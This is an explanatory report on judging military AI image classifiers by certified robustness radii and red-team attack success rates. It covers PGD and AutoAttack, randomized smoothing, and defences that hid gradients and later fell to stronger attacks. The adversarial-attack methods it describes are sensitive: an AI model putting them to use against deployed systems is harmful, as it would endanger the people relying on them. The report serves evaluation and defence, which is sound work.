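# Certified robustness radii and attack success rates as acceptance evidence for military AI

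## What do the two measures tell a military buyer?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In the standard case, an attacker slightly changes each pixel of a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, so that the picture looks the same to a person but receives a different label. Such inputs are simple to make. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attacker can use the same kind of procedure that trains the model, gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in whichever direction most improves a score. Models also tend to assign high confidence to the resulting wrong answers. An armed force that uses a classifier to tell tanks from lorries in drone footage has to expect opponents with a reason to try this.

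A buyer who wants evidence that a system resists such manipulation can ask testers to attack it and report the attack success rate. This is the share of attacked inputs, or of attempts, on which a stated attack produced the intended wrong output. The buyer can also ask for certificates. A certificate is a proof, or a claim with a stated probability of error, that no change from a given set alters the model's output on one input.

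### Threat models and the size of a change

A buyer can interpret either measure only alongside a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what knowledge and access the attacker has. An attacker with a copy of the model and its trained parameters can compute which pixel changes reduce its accuracy most, while one who can only submit images and see the resulting labels has to find those changes by trial and error.

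Most research expresses the permitted changes as a distance. An ℓp norm measures the size of δ, the list of differences between the original image and the altered one. The two most common norms in the literature are ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.

Limits stated in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are not interchangeable. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1 in 255 brightness steps. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by up to eight steps, and changing them all by eight steps gives an ℓ2 size of about 12.2. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is far tighter for changes across the whole image, allowing about a third of a step per number if spread evenly, but it also lets the attacker change a single number by half its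 range. A tester therefore cannot check a supplier's promise of robustness "up to 0.5" unless the supplier names the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

For a given image and norm, r\* is the size of the smallest change that makes the model switch to another class. An attack searches for a class-changing image as close as possible to the original, so a successful attack at distance 0.9 shows that r\* is at most 0.9. The certified radius is the largest radius within which a certificate rules out a class change, so it can never exceed r\*. If the certified radius is 0.4, the buyer knows only that r\* is between 0.4 and 0.9. Suppliers can compute certified radii in several ways, chiefly randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and bound propagation, which works through the model layer by layer to compute limits on its output.

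A certificate guarantees that an output is stable, but not that it is correct. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with the same score for every input, which would be certified everywhere but useless. They add that an image an enemy has already altered can be certified with the wrong label, so a certificate on an image from the field does not show that the image is free of tampering. They conclude that current guarantees may amount to more "security theater than actual security".

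That criticism is sound for an operator who reads a certificate as an all-clear, but it has less force in an acceptance test. There the evaluator knows each image's true label and source, as in the academic setting where, according to the paper, the usual reading of a certificate is correct. The paper's warning about disclosure does apply to procurement. An attacker can use certificates to rule out places where adversarial examples cannot lie and so narrow the search, and Cullen and colleagues advise that only people with trusted access to the model should see them. A buyer who followed this advice would have to handle a list of certified radii as sensitive data.

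### A lower bound and an upper bound

To test a model on a whole test set rather than one image, a tester fixes a radius and counts the inputs that pass at that radius. A buyer would like to know the model's true robust accuracy, which is the share of labelled test inputs for which the model correctly labels both the original and every permitted altered version. Nobody can measure this directly on a large network, because a single image has far too many permitted versions to try. Two other shares can be measured, and they give a lower and an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

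Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated radius. Each of these inputs is robust, since the certificate covers every permitted change. Certification methods can miss some robust inputs, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

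Empirical robust accuracy is the share of labelled test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated set of attacks. Every truly robust input belongs to this group, since no permitted attack can break it. The group may also include inputs that a better attack would have broken. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, and

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

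Suppose a model correctly classifies 92 of 100 test images without an attack. Attacks within the threat model cause it to misclassify 22 of those 92, which leaves 70. A certification method run at the same radius certifies 55.

| Result at the stated radius | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 8 |
| Correct at first, broken by an attack | 22 |
| Correct, survived the attacks, no certificate | 15 |
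| Correct and certified | 55 |

True robust accuracy on these images lies between 55 and 70 percent. The 15 images in the third row are undecided because each may have an adversarial example that the testers missed, or may be robust in a way that the method could not prove. The certificates show that the model meets a contract requirement of 50 percent, and the attacks show that it fails one of 75 percent, but the buyer cannot tell whether it meets one of 60 percent. Further attacks can only lower the upper bound of 70 percent, and a sharper certification method applied to the same model can only raise the lower bound of 55 percent, so spending money on either can narrow the gap but does not make the system more robust.

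The attack success rate in this example depends on the denominator. The attack succeeded on 22 images, which is about 24 percent of the 92 that the model got right before the attack and 22 percent of all 100. Subtracting either figure from 100 does not give the empirical robust accuracy of 70 percent, because the eight images that the model got wrong without an attack also lower robust accuracy. A report that gives a success rate without the robust accuracy should therefore also give the denominator and the accuracy before attack.

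The ordering holds only if both figures come from the same model, the same inputs and the same threat model, and testers can easily break one of these conditions by accident. With randomized smoothing, the certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so a tester who attacks only the underlying network is measuring a different classifier. A certificate in ℓ2 and an attack in ℓ∞ bound different quantities. A certificate based on random sampling can also be wrong with a probability of up to α, the confidence parameter, so the lower bound is not certain.

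Results for each image are more useful to the buyer than the two totals. If an attack breaks a certified image within the same threat model, the certification or the attack contains a mistake, except in rare cases of sampling error. Totals of 55 and 70 would look consistent even if they included several such images.

The range from 55 to 70 also applies only to these 100 images. If they are a random sample of what the system will meet in service, sampling error is roughly ten percentage points either way on the lower figure and nine on the upper. That is a generous assumption in military work. Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, written at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, warn that a test set with too little variety biases the result in an unknown direction. Adding more images of the same kind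 reduces sampling error without removing that bias.

### Acceptance, and what US rules require

Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that a delivered product meets the contract. An acceptance criterion is a condition for that agreement, stated along with how it will be checked. In the United States, the evidence comes largely from developmental and operational testing, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes for the Air Force. Developmental testing runs throughout the acquisition process and checks whether the system meets its technical specifications and contract requirements. Operational testing comes afterwards and measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the system under conditions as close as possible to combat. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

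Certified accuracy and empirical robust accuracy at a stated radius are technical measurements on a component, so they suit developmental testing. They don't show whether a crew would notice a mislabelled vehicle, or whether a second sensor would correct the error. The National Academies also found that the old sequence, with its clear line between the two phases, does not suit AI, because developers have to retrain models as conditions change. Each robustness figure applies to one model with one set of trained parameters, so the buyer needs both figures again after retraining.

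It also matters who does the measuring. Brown and colleagues separate the developer, often a contractor, from an independent evaluator who holds test data the developer has never seen, and they recommend that the evaluator measure performance under small perturbations of the input. The developer's own assessment should not replace this check. They observe that developers have a very strong motive to meet whatever criteria the evaluator sets. A criterion tied to one named attack therefore encourages them to tune the model against that attack.

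The main US rule on the subject is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing is a realistic trial of how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual lists "robustness against adversarial inputs" among the measures of model performance that testers should evaluate, along with accuracy, precision and recall. It requires live-fire tests to include evasion (which covers deliberate attempts to deceive a system into inaccurate results), data poisoning (manipulating the data that developers use to train, validate or test a model), and interrogation and extraction (ways of drawing information out of a system).

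The manual requires each programme to write a test strategy that includes metrics such as accuracy and explains how it will derive further ones for its own system and mission. The manual specifies no pass mark, norm, radius, list of attacks or minimum robust accuracy, but the strategy's writers could choose to include a certified radius or a ceiling on attack success.

A provision on contracts is more immediately useful to a buyer. Test organisations are to work with the programme manager on terms that give them access to the developer's training and validation data and to the models, including "architectures and trained parameters". Bound propagation and attacks that compute gradients directly both need those parameters, while randomized smoothing needs only the ability to run the model many times. A buyer who signs a contract without this access loses much of the ability to check the supplier's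 figures.

Readers who know the research literature could misread the word "certifications" in the manual. The paragraph under that heading makes the programme manager responsible for completing "required certifications" under two other Pentagon issuances. These are programme approvals, unrelated to mathematical certificates, and they do not show that a supplier has proved anything about a robustness radius.

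The manual had not changed by the middle of 2026. In July, the official list of issuances, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* (the Pentagon now uses that name for the department), still carried it under its original date with no change number. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a page kept by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office issued the manual, listed it that month as one of five manuals under a parent instruction. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which records major policy updates, showed no revision of that instruction as of June. A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), took effect in February, but the official list includes it alongside 5000.101, not as a replacement. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is a guidebook for the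 earlier phase of testing.

The manual has changed less than the office behind it. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website, and that the Pentagon was defending cuts to the office as a way to save money. Outsiders can no longer use the website to see how testers apply the manual to real programmes.

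The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and expressly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers an image classifier in a targeting aid but not a language model that summarises intelligence reports. The Pentagon is nonetheless looking for ways to test such models. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit invited proposals for a common test system that could evaluate any contractor's AI. The requirements included "automated red-teaming", in which software attacks the model with hostile prompts and attack patterns. Such a system directly produces a record of which attacks worked and which failed.

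## What does a red team's success rate establish?

A red team is a group of testers who attack a system as an enemy would. To test an image classifier, it mostly runs a computer search for adversarial examples, with a fixed limit on how much each image may be changed. A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

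### How the search works

Most testers use projected gradient descent, or PGD. They begin by choosing a loss, a score that rises as the model moves away from the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss, and how steeply. They move the image one step in that direction, pull back any value that has left the permitted range, and repeat. In symbols,

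x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η ∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)),

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k steps, L is the loss, η is the step size, and P is the projection, the operation that returns the image to the permitted set. Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, testers use only the sign of the gradient, so each value moves up or down by the same amount. Suppose the limit is 8/255, the step is 2/255, and a pixel starts at brightness 120 out of 255. It can reach 122 after one round and 128 after four, and then the projection stops it from going higher.

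*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two reasons why PGD can miss an adversarial example that exists. One is the fixed step size. In their runs, the loss levelled off after a few iterations for most step sizes, so a report of "1,000 iterations" does not show that an attack was strong. The other is the cross-entropy loss. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the model's raw class scores by a large constant can create that certainty, so a developer can raise the measured robustness this way without changing any of the model's decisions.

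Croce and Hein's version of PGD adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of twice the limit. At intervals, it checks whether fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or the best result has stalled. If either is true, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. Croce and Hein also proposed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. It divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong-class score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant changes both gaps by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

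### From a search to a score

AutoAttack, the battery that Croce and Hein built, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- the improved PGD with cross-entropy;
- the improved PGD with the ratio loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

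An image counts as broken if any of the four breaks it, and the images that survive all four give the empirical robust accuracy.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public leaderboard with accompanying software, shows how attack results are counted on 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The model labels 46 of them correctly. An ordinary PGD attack leaves it at 58 percent robust accuracy. The improved PGD with cross-entropy breaks 19 of the 46, and the version with the ratio loss breaks one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 images, or 52 percent. The same model scores 59.53 percent against all four attacks on the full test set. More attacks can only lower a score on the same images, but the 50-image sample is small enough that its 52 percent result has a 95 percent interval of roughly 39 to 65.

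When Croce and Hein ran the full battery on 49 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, where the two figures were within 0.03 points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. The choice of attack can also change which model looks better. *Adversarial Robustness Does Not Entail Human-aligned Categorization* (2026) compares PGD with AutoAttack on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. For eleven of the paper's models, robust accuracy is between 2.3 and 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. One model leads another by 48.4 to 46.0 percent under PGD but trails it by 42.4 to 43.1 percent under AutoAttack.

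The best entries on RobustBench in spring 2026 were:

| Test set and limit | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

An ordinary model with no defence scores zero on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet. Even the best ImageNet model misclassifies about 24 percent of the images it first got right after changes of at most four brightness steps per value. These are leaderboard records, and better results may exist elsewhere, since *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's robust CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024.

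A military buyer should also check what the leaderboard excludes. Croce and colleagues generally accept only models that have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimization loop while classifying. They explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. A supplier therefore cannot rely on an AutoAttack score alone if its product adds random noise to each image or cleans each image through repeated optimization.

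### Per input, per attempt and best of k

"Success rate" can refer to several quantities. Suppose a red team attacks 100 images ten times each, from different random starting points, and 60 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 6 percent. The success rate per input counts an image as broken if any of its ten attempts worked, so it depends on how the successes are distributed. It is 6 percent if they were all on the same six images and 40 percent if they were spread over 40 images.

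The best-of-k rate is the share of inputs on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it never falls as k grows. AutoAttack's score is a best-of-k rate with up to 20 searches per image: one with cross-entropy, nine with the ratio loss, nine with FAB and one with Square Attack. A supplier who reports results from a single attempt per image has given the model a much easier test. The appropriate k depends on the mission. An enemy who paints a vehicle before a raid may get one try, while one who has captured a copy of the model can test attacks on it until one works.

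The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack only if it gives a label chosen in advance. Making a classifier call a tank an ambulance is harder than making it call the tank anything other than a tank, so the best possible untargeted attack succeeds at least as often as the best targeted one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting convention that researchers test a new attack with targets and a new defence against untargeted attacks, which is the harder task in each case. A supplier that reports only targeted attacks on its own product has chosen the easier test to pass.

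Targeted results can still be useful. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses them on ImageNet because an untargeted success there may only confuse two similar breeds of dog. Similarly, an attack that makes a classifier mistake one model of lorry for another may not matter to a commander. A buyer can list the confusions that would change a decision and count any of them as a success.

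### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a red team attacks 300 randomly sampled inputs once each and never succeeds. If the attack's true success rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 1 percent. For n trials without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n.

A small rate per attempt grows quickly with repetition. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is

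1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Even if a red team fails in all 300 of its attempts, the true success rate could still be 1 percent. At that rate, 50 attempts on new inputs would produce at least one success about 39 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of any success in 50 such attempts is at most 5 percent, the red team would need to make about 2,900 attempts without a success.

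The 64 percent figure also assumes that every input is equally easy to attack. If attacks always succeed on 2 percent of inputs and never on the rest, the average success rate per attempt is still 2 percent, but 50 attempts on each input break only 2 percent of inputs. The real figure can lie anywhere between 2 and 64 percent, so a buyer who cares about persistent attackers needs repeated attempts on each input, with each input's results recorded separately. An attacker who learns from failures can do better than 64 percent, because the attempts are no longer independent. Square Attack works this way, keeping the random changes that help and building on them.

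All these limits concern the attack the red team ran. The testers can generalize to other inputs because they drew the inputs at random from some population. They did not draw the attack at random, so they can't generalize in the same way to other attacks, and an enemy is free to pick one of those.

K-winners-take-all, a defence from 2020, shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the others to zero, which, as Tramèr and colleagues explain, deliberately hides the gradient from attackers. The version that Croce and Hein tested correctly labelled 7,928 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. FAB, which needs gradients, broke none of them. By the statistics above, FAB's success rate is therefore below 0.04 percent with 95 percent confidence. That bound is correct for FAB but does not apply to Square Attack, which broke about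 74 percent of the same images under the same perturbation limit.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

The k-winners-take-all paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4 percent. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50 percent, and RobustBench now lists 7.40 percent after a longer run with more random restarts.

Other defences have failed in the same way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference accepted in 2018, all of which were said to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or unusable. The researchers defeated six of those seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker set in each defence's paper.

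Researchers responded by testing new defences with adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their own developers, and found attacks that cut the accuracy of every one to substantially below what its developers had claimed. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They concluded that testers cannot automate adaptive attacks, because no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences.

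That conclusion counts against treating AutoAttack as a pass mark, and Croce and Hein themselves present it only as a "minimal test for any new defense". The RobustBench leaderboard has examples of what it misses. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes an addition to already trained models and reports that it raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71 to 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56 to 62.12 percent on ImageNet. RobustBench lists the modified models at 73.10 percent on CIFAR-10, after stronger attacks, and 58.92 percent on ImageNet. Both figures are slightly below those of the unmodified models. Another entry scored 71.28 percent under AutoAttack but fell to 64.20 percent when testers added attack images made on a related model.

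A buyer can at least check whether a red team's attack was working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- an attacker without access to the model does better than one with it;
- random guessing finds failures that the gradient search missed;
- a larger permitted change does not raise the success rate;
- the attack still fails on some images when the permitted change is unlimited.

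These checks take little effort, and any of them can expose a poor test, but passing them all does not establish that a test is good. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) examines defences that inject random noise into the network and argues that a model can show none of the five signs even when its gradients are hidden.

Some results have held up much better. One of the two defences in the 2018 group that did not rely on faulty gradients used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 47.04 percent on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate the claim, AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.04 percent two years later, and RobustBench still listed that result in 2026. A three-point drop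 over eight years of public scrutiny is a good record, but not a proof. The protection is also limited to the kind of change the developers trained against, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that it does not carry over to other threat models.

A supplier's new, unpublished defence has had no such scrutiny. A red team's success rate against it depends heavily on how skilled the team was, how long it worked and whether it knew how the defence operates. Without that information, a buyer cannot tell whether the result is like that of adversarial training or that of k-winners-take-all.

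### Objects, systems and operators

Attack tests have a major advantage over certificates because they don't need an exact mathematical description of the permitted changes. A camouflage net, a muddy lens or a plywood decoy has no natural ℓp radius, but a red team can test a camera against any of them and record what happens. Researchers have developed certificates for some physical threats, including adversarial patches on images. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to attack an Air Force system even when its computer networks are secure. It also describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier read them as speed limit signs.

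Physical trials are slow, and their results are easy to overstate. In a test of a drone's vehicle detector, a red team might cover a lorry with a printed pattern and fly the drone past it ten times, recording 30 frames on each pass. Frames from one pass share the same light, height and angle, so the detector tends to find the lorry in all of them or none. If it always does, the test contains ten independent trials, and finding the lorry in every frame gives an upper limit of about 26 percent on the attack's success rate. Treating all 300 frames as independent would put that limit at 1 percent. The contract should therefore require results to be counted by pass, and specify how many frames in a row the detector must miss for a pass to count as a successful attack.

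A red team can also attack the system around the model. The National Academies consider cyber access the most likely route, since an enemy who gets into the system can alter the data, the software, the model or its output without having to perturb an image. They recommend a well-resourced red team with current knowledge of attacks during developmental testing. They do not expect testing to find everything, because testers cannot try every possible breach or every trigger that an enemy might have hidden in a model through its training data. They suggest that testers plant a simulated trigger, make the model fail, and check whether the system's monitoring detects the failure.

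Operators are part of the system too, and a certificate on the classifier does not show whether they will catch its errors. A red team can run the attack with the operators in place and count how often it leads to a wrong decision. That rate may be much higher or lower than the classifier's own failure rate.

The statistics become less reliable when the system remembers earlier events. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) study systems built from AI agents, which pursue assigned goals, choose their own sources and tools, and can retain information between sessions. Each output becomes the next input, so repeated trials are harder to interpret than they are for a single classification. An agent with memory can also change from week to week without a declared update. A red team can make its attempts comparable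 by resetting the memory before each one, but the deployed system may seldom be in that state.

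## How does randomized smoothing produce a certified radius?

A red team can report only on the attacks it ran, but randomized smoothing provides a guarantee by changing how the system classifies an image. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies them all and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can barely change the share of copies that receive each label.

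The method began in research on privacy. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record hardly affects the distribution of results. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. With enough noise in the network, a change to the image within a set size limit can raise or lower each label's average score only by a known factor and a small constant. If the leading label is far enough ahead, no such change can put another label in front. Their method reached a certified accuracy of 60 percent on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, but lost 8.5 points of ordinary accuracy.

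The privacy inequalities understate how robust the vote is. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced them with an exact calculation. They start from any classifier f, the base classifier, and define the smoothed classifier g as

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The last expression means that every pixel value receives its own random noise, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If f gives the winning class to a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and p_A is above one half, then g returns the same class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

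R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Here Φ(t) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, a bare majority gives a radius near zero and a 90 percent vote gives a radius of about 1.28σ.

### Why the vote holds within the radius

Suppose a tester knows only that f labels at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of an image x as "tank". If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the noisy copies keep the same spread but are centered on x + δ. The smoothed classifier still returns "tank" if f gives that label to more than half of these new copies.

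To be safe, the tester has to assume the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. That classifier gives "tank" its share p_A of the old cloud but as little as possible of the new one, so it answers "tank" for the noisy images that are most common in the old cloud relative to the new one. Both clouds are bell curves with the same spread, so the ratio of their densities depends only on how far an image lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "tank" in the half-space on the near side and another class on the far side. Cohen and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on statistical tests, to show that any other "tank" region with the same share of the old cloud has at least as large a share of the new one.

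The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Measured along δ, the old cloud is a bell curve centred on x with standard deviation σ, so the boundary that leaves a share p_A on the near side lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x. The attack moves the centre of the cloud towards that boundary by ‖δ‖, the ℓ2 size of the change. The "tank" share in the worst case falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

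The proof uses only f's vote under noise, so f could be a convolutional network, a transformer or a program that itself makes random choices. The proof also holds however the attacker found δ. Only the length of δ enters the formula, so an attacker with a full copy of the model and unlimited computing time faces the same limit as one who guesses.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that improving the formula requires more information about f. For any change longer than R, some classifier fits the observed vote but would make g's answer change. The real f is usually a different classifier, so the true robust distance can be much larger than R. In one example they construct, g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

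The exact calculation gives a much larger radius than the earlier privacy-based method. When 90 percent of the votes go to one class and the other 10 percent to a single rival, the radius is 1.28σ with the exact calculation and about 0.39σ with the privacy-based bound.

### One image, from votes to radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. For example, the tester might start with a drone photograph of a tank, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and add noise with σ = 0.5.

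1. The tester classifies a small batch of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, to guess the winning class. It is "tank".
2. The tester draws 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts the "tank" votes. Suppose there are 90,000.
3. The observed share of 0.9 could be a little lucky. A standard formula for proportions gives a lower confidence limit of about 0.897, which is too high with a probability of at most α = 0.001.
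4. The radius is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.897) ≈ 0.5 × 1.265 ≈ 0.63.

An attack of size 0.6 would leave "tank" with at least 52.6 percent of the vote, even for the worst-case classifier. An attack of size 0.7 could reduce that share to 44.6 percent in the worst case, so the certificate does not cover attacks of that size, although this model may withstand all of them. If the lower limit had been below one half, the procedure would have abstained.

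Step 4 assumes that every vote not cast for "tank" went to a single other class. The full theorem uses an upper limit p_B on the runner-up's share and gives R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). With 45 percent for "tank" and no other class above 10 percent, the full version would certify a radius of about 0.29, while the simple version would abstain. Cohen and colleagues use the simple version because, in their experience, most of the remaining votes do go to a single class.

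Within a radius of 0.63, an attacker can change 100 pixel values by 16 brightness steps each. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a typical ℓ2 size of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius. The base classifier therefore has to recognise a tank under heavy noise for the vote to resist a change too small to see.

### How much noise to add

For a given vote, the radius is proportional to the noise level σ, but raising σ also changes the vote because noise hides the object. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a separate model for each noise level. The first column of figures gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy without an attack, and the others give its certified accuracy.

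| σ | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the finite number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower confidence limit stays just under 1, which limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.12 that is 0.46, so no image can be certified at a radius of 0.5, however robust the model is.

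The supplier must fix a single σ for the delivered product in advance. Research papers often report the best result at each radius across several noise levels. A supplier who quoted 83 percent without attack, 61 percent at 0.25 and 22 percent at 1.0 from this table would be describing three different models. Choosing σ separately for each image does not solve this, because the proof requires the same σ for the original and altered images, and an attacker who alters the image could also change the σ chosen for it.

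Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information. If a system averages each two-by-two block of pixels before classifying, the noise in each average has half the standard deviation. The supplier can then double σ and certify twice the radius with the same votes. However, changing every value by a fixed amount also produces twice the ℓ2 distance on an image with four times as many pixels, so the doubled radius does not protect against a larger uniform change.

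The type of noise also determines the shape of the certified region. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction gives an ℓ2 ball. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work on other shapes.

### Getting a stronger vote

For a fixed σ, this theorem gives a larger radius only if the base classifier classifies noisy copies of the input more consistently. Most of the progress since 2019 has come from improving that consistency without changing the theorem.

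The first step was to train the classifier on noisy images, since ordinary training doesn't include heavy noise. Lecuyer and colleagues found that leaving the noise out of training brought certified accuracy close to zero. Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier with the same noise level, σ, that they used in the vote. Training with a different level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to lower it more than too much.

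Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training. They used projected gradient descent to search for a change to an image that lowers the correct class's average score over many noisy copies, then trained the base classifier on noisy versions of the altered image. Ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the base classifier on its own, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy. Using the same network design and certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues, they raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49 to 56 percent. Less successful training would have made the votes closer and the radii smaller, but each radius would still have been valid.

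Both approaches require the developer to train the classifier for noise. Denoised smoothing avoids this by using a second network to remove the noise from each copy before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Lecuyer and colleagues had already done something similar on ImageNet, placing a small denoising network before a ready-made classifier and then briefly retraining the classifier to work with it. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing it, so it is already good at the task smoothing needs and can be paired with an ordinary classifier. The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier together as f. The denoiser may turn a noisy image of a tank into a convincing lorry, which takes votes from the correct class and shrinks the radius but does not make it false.

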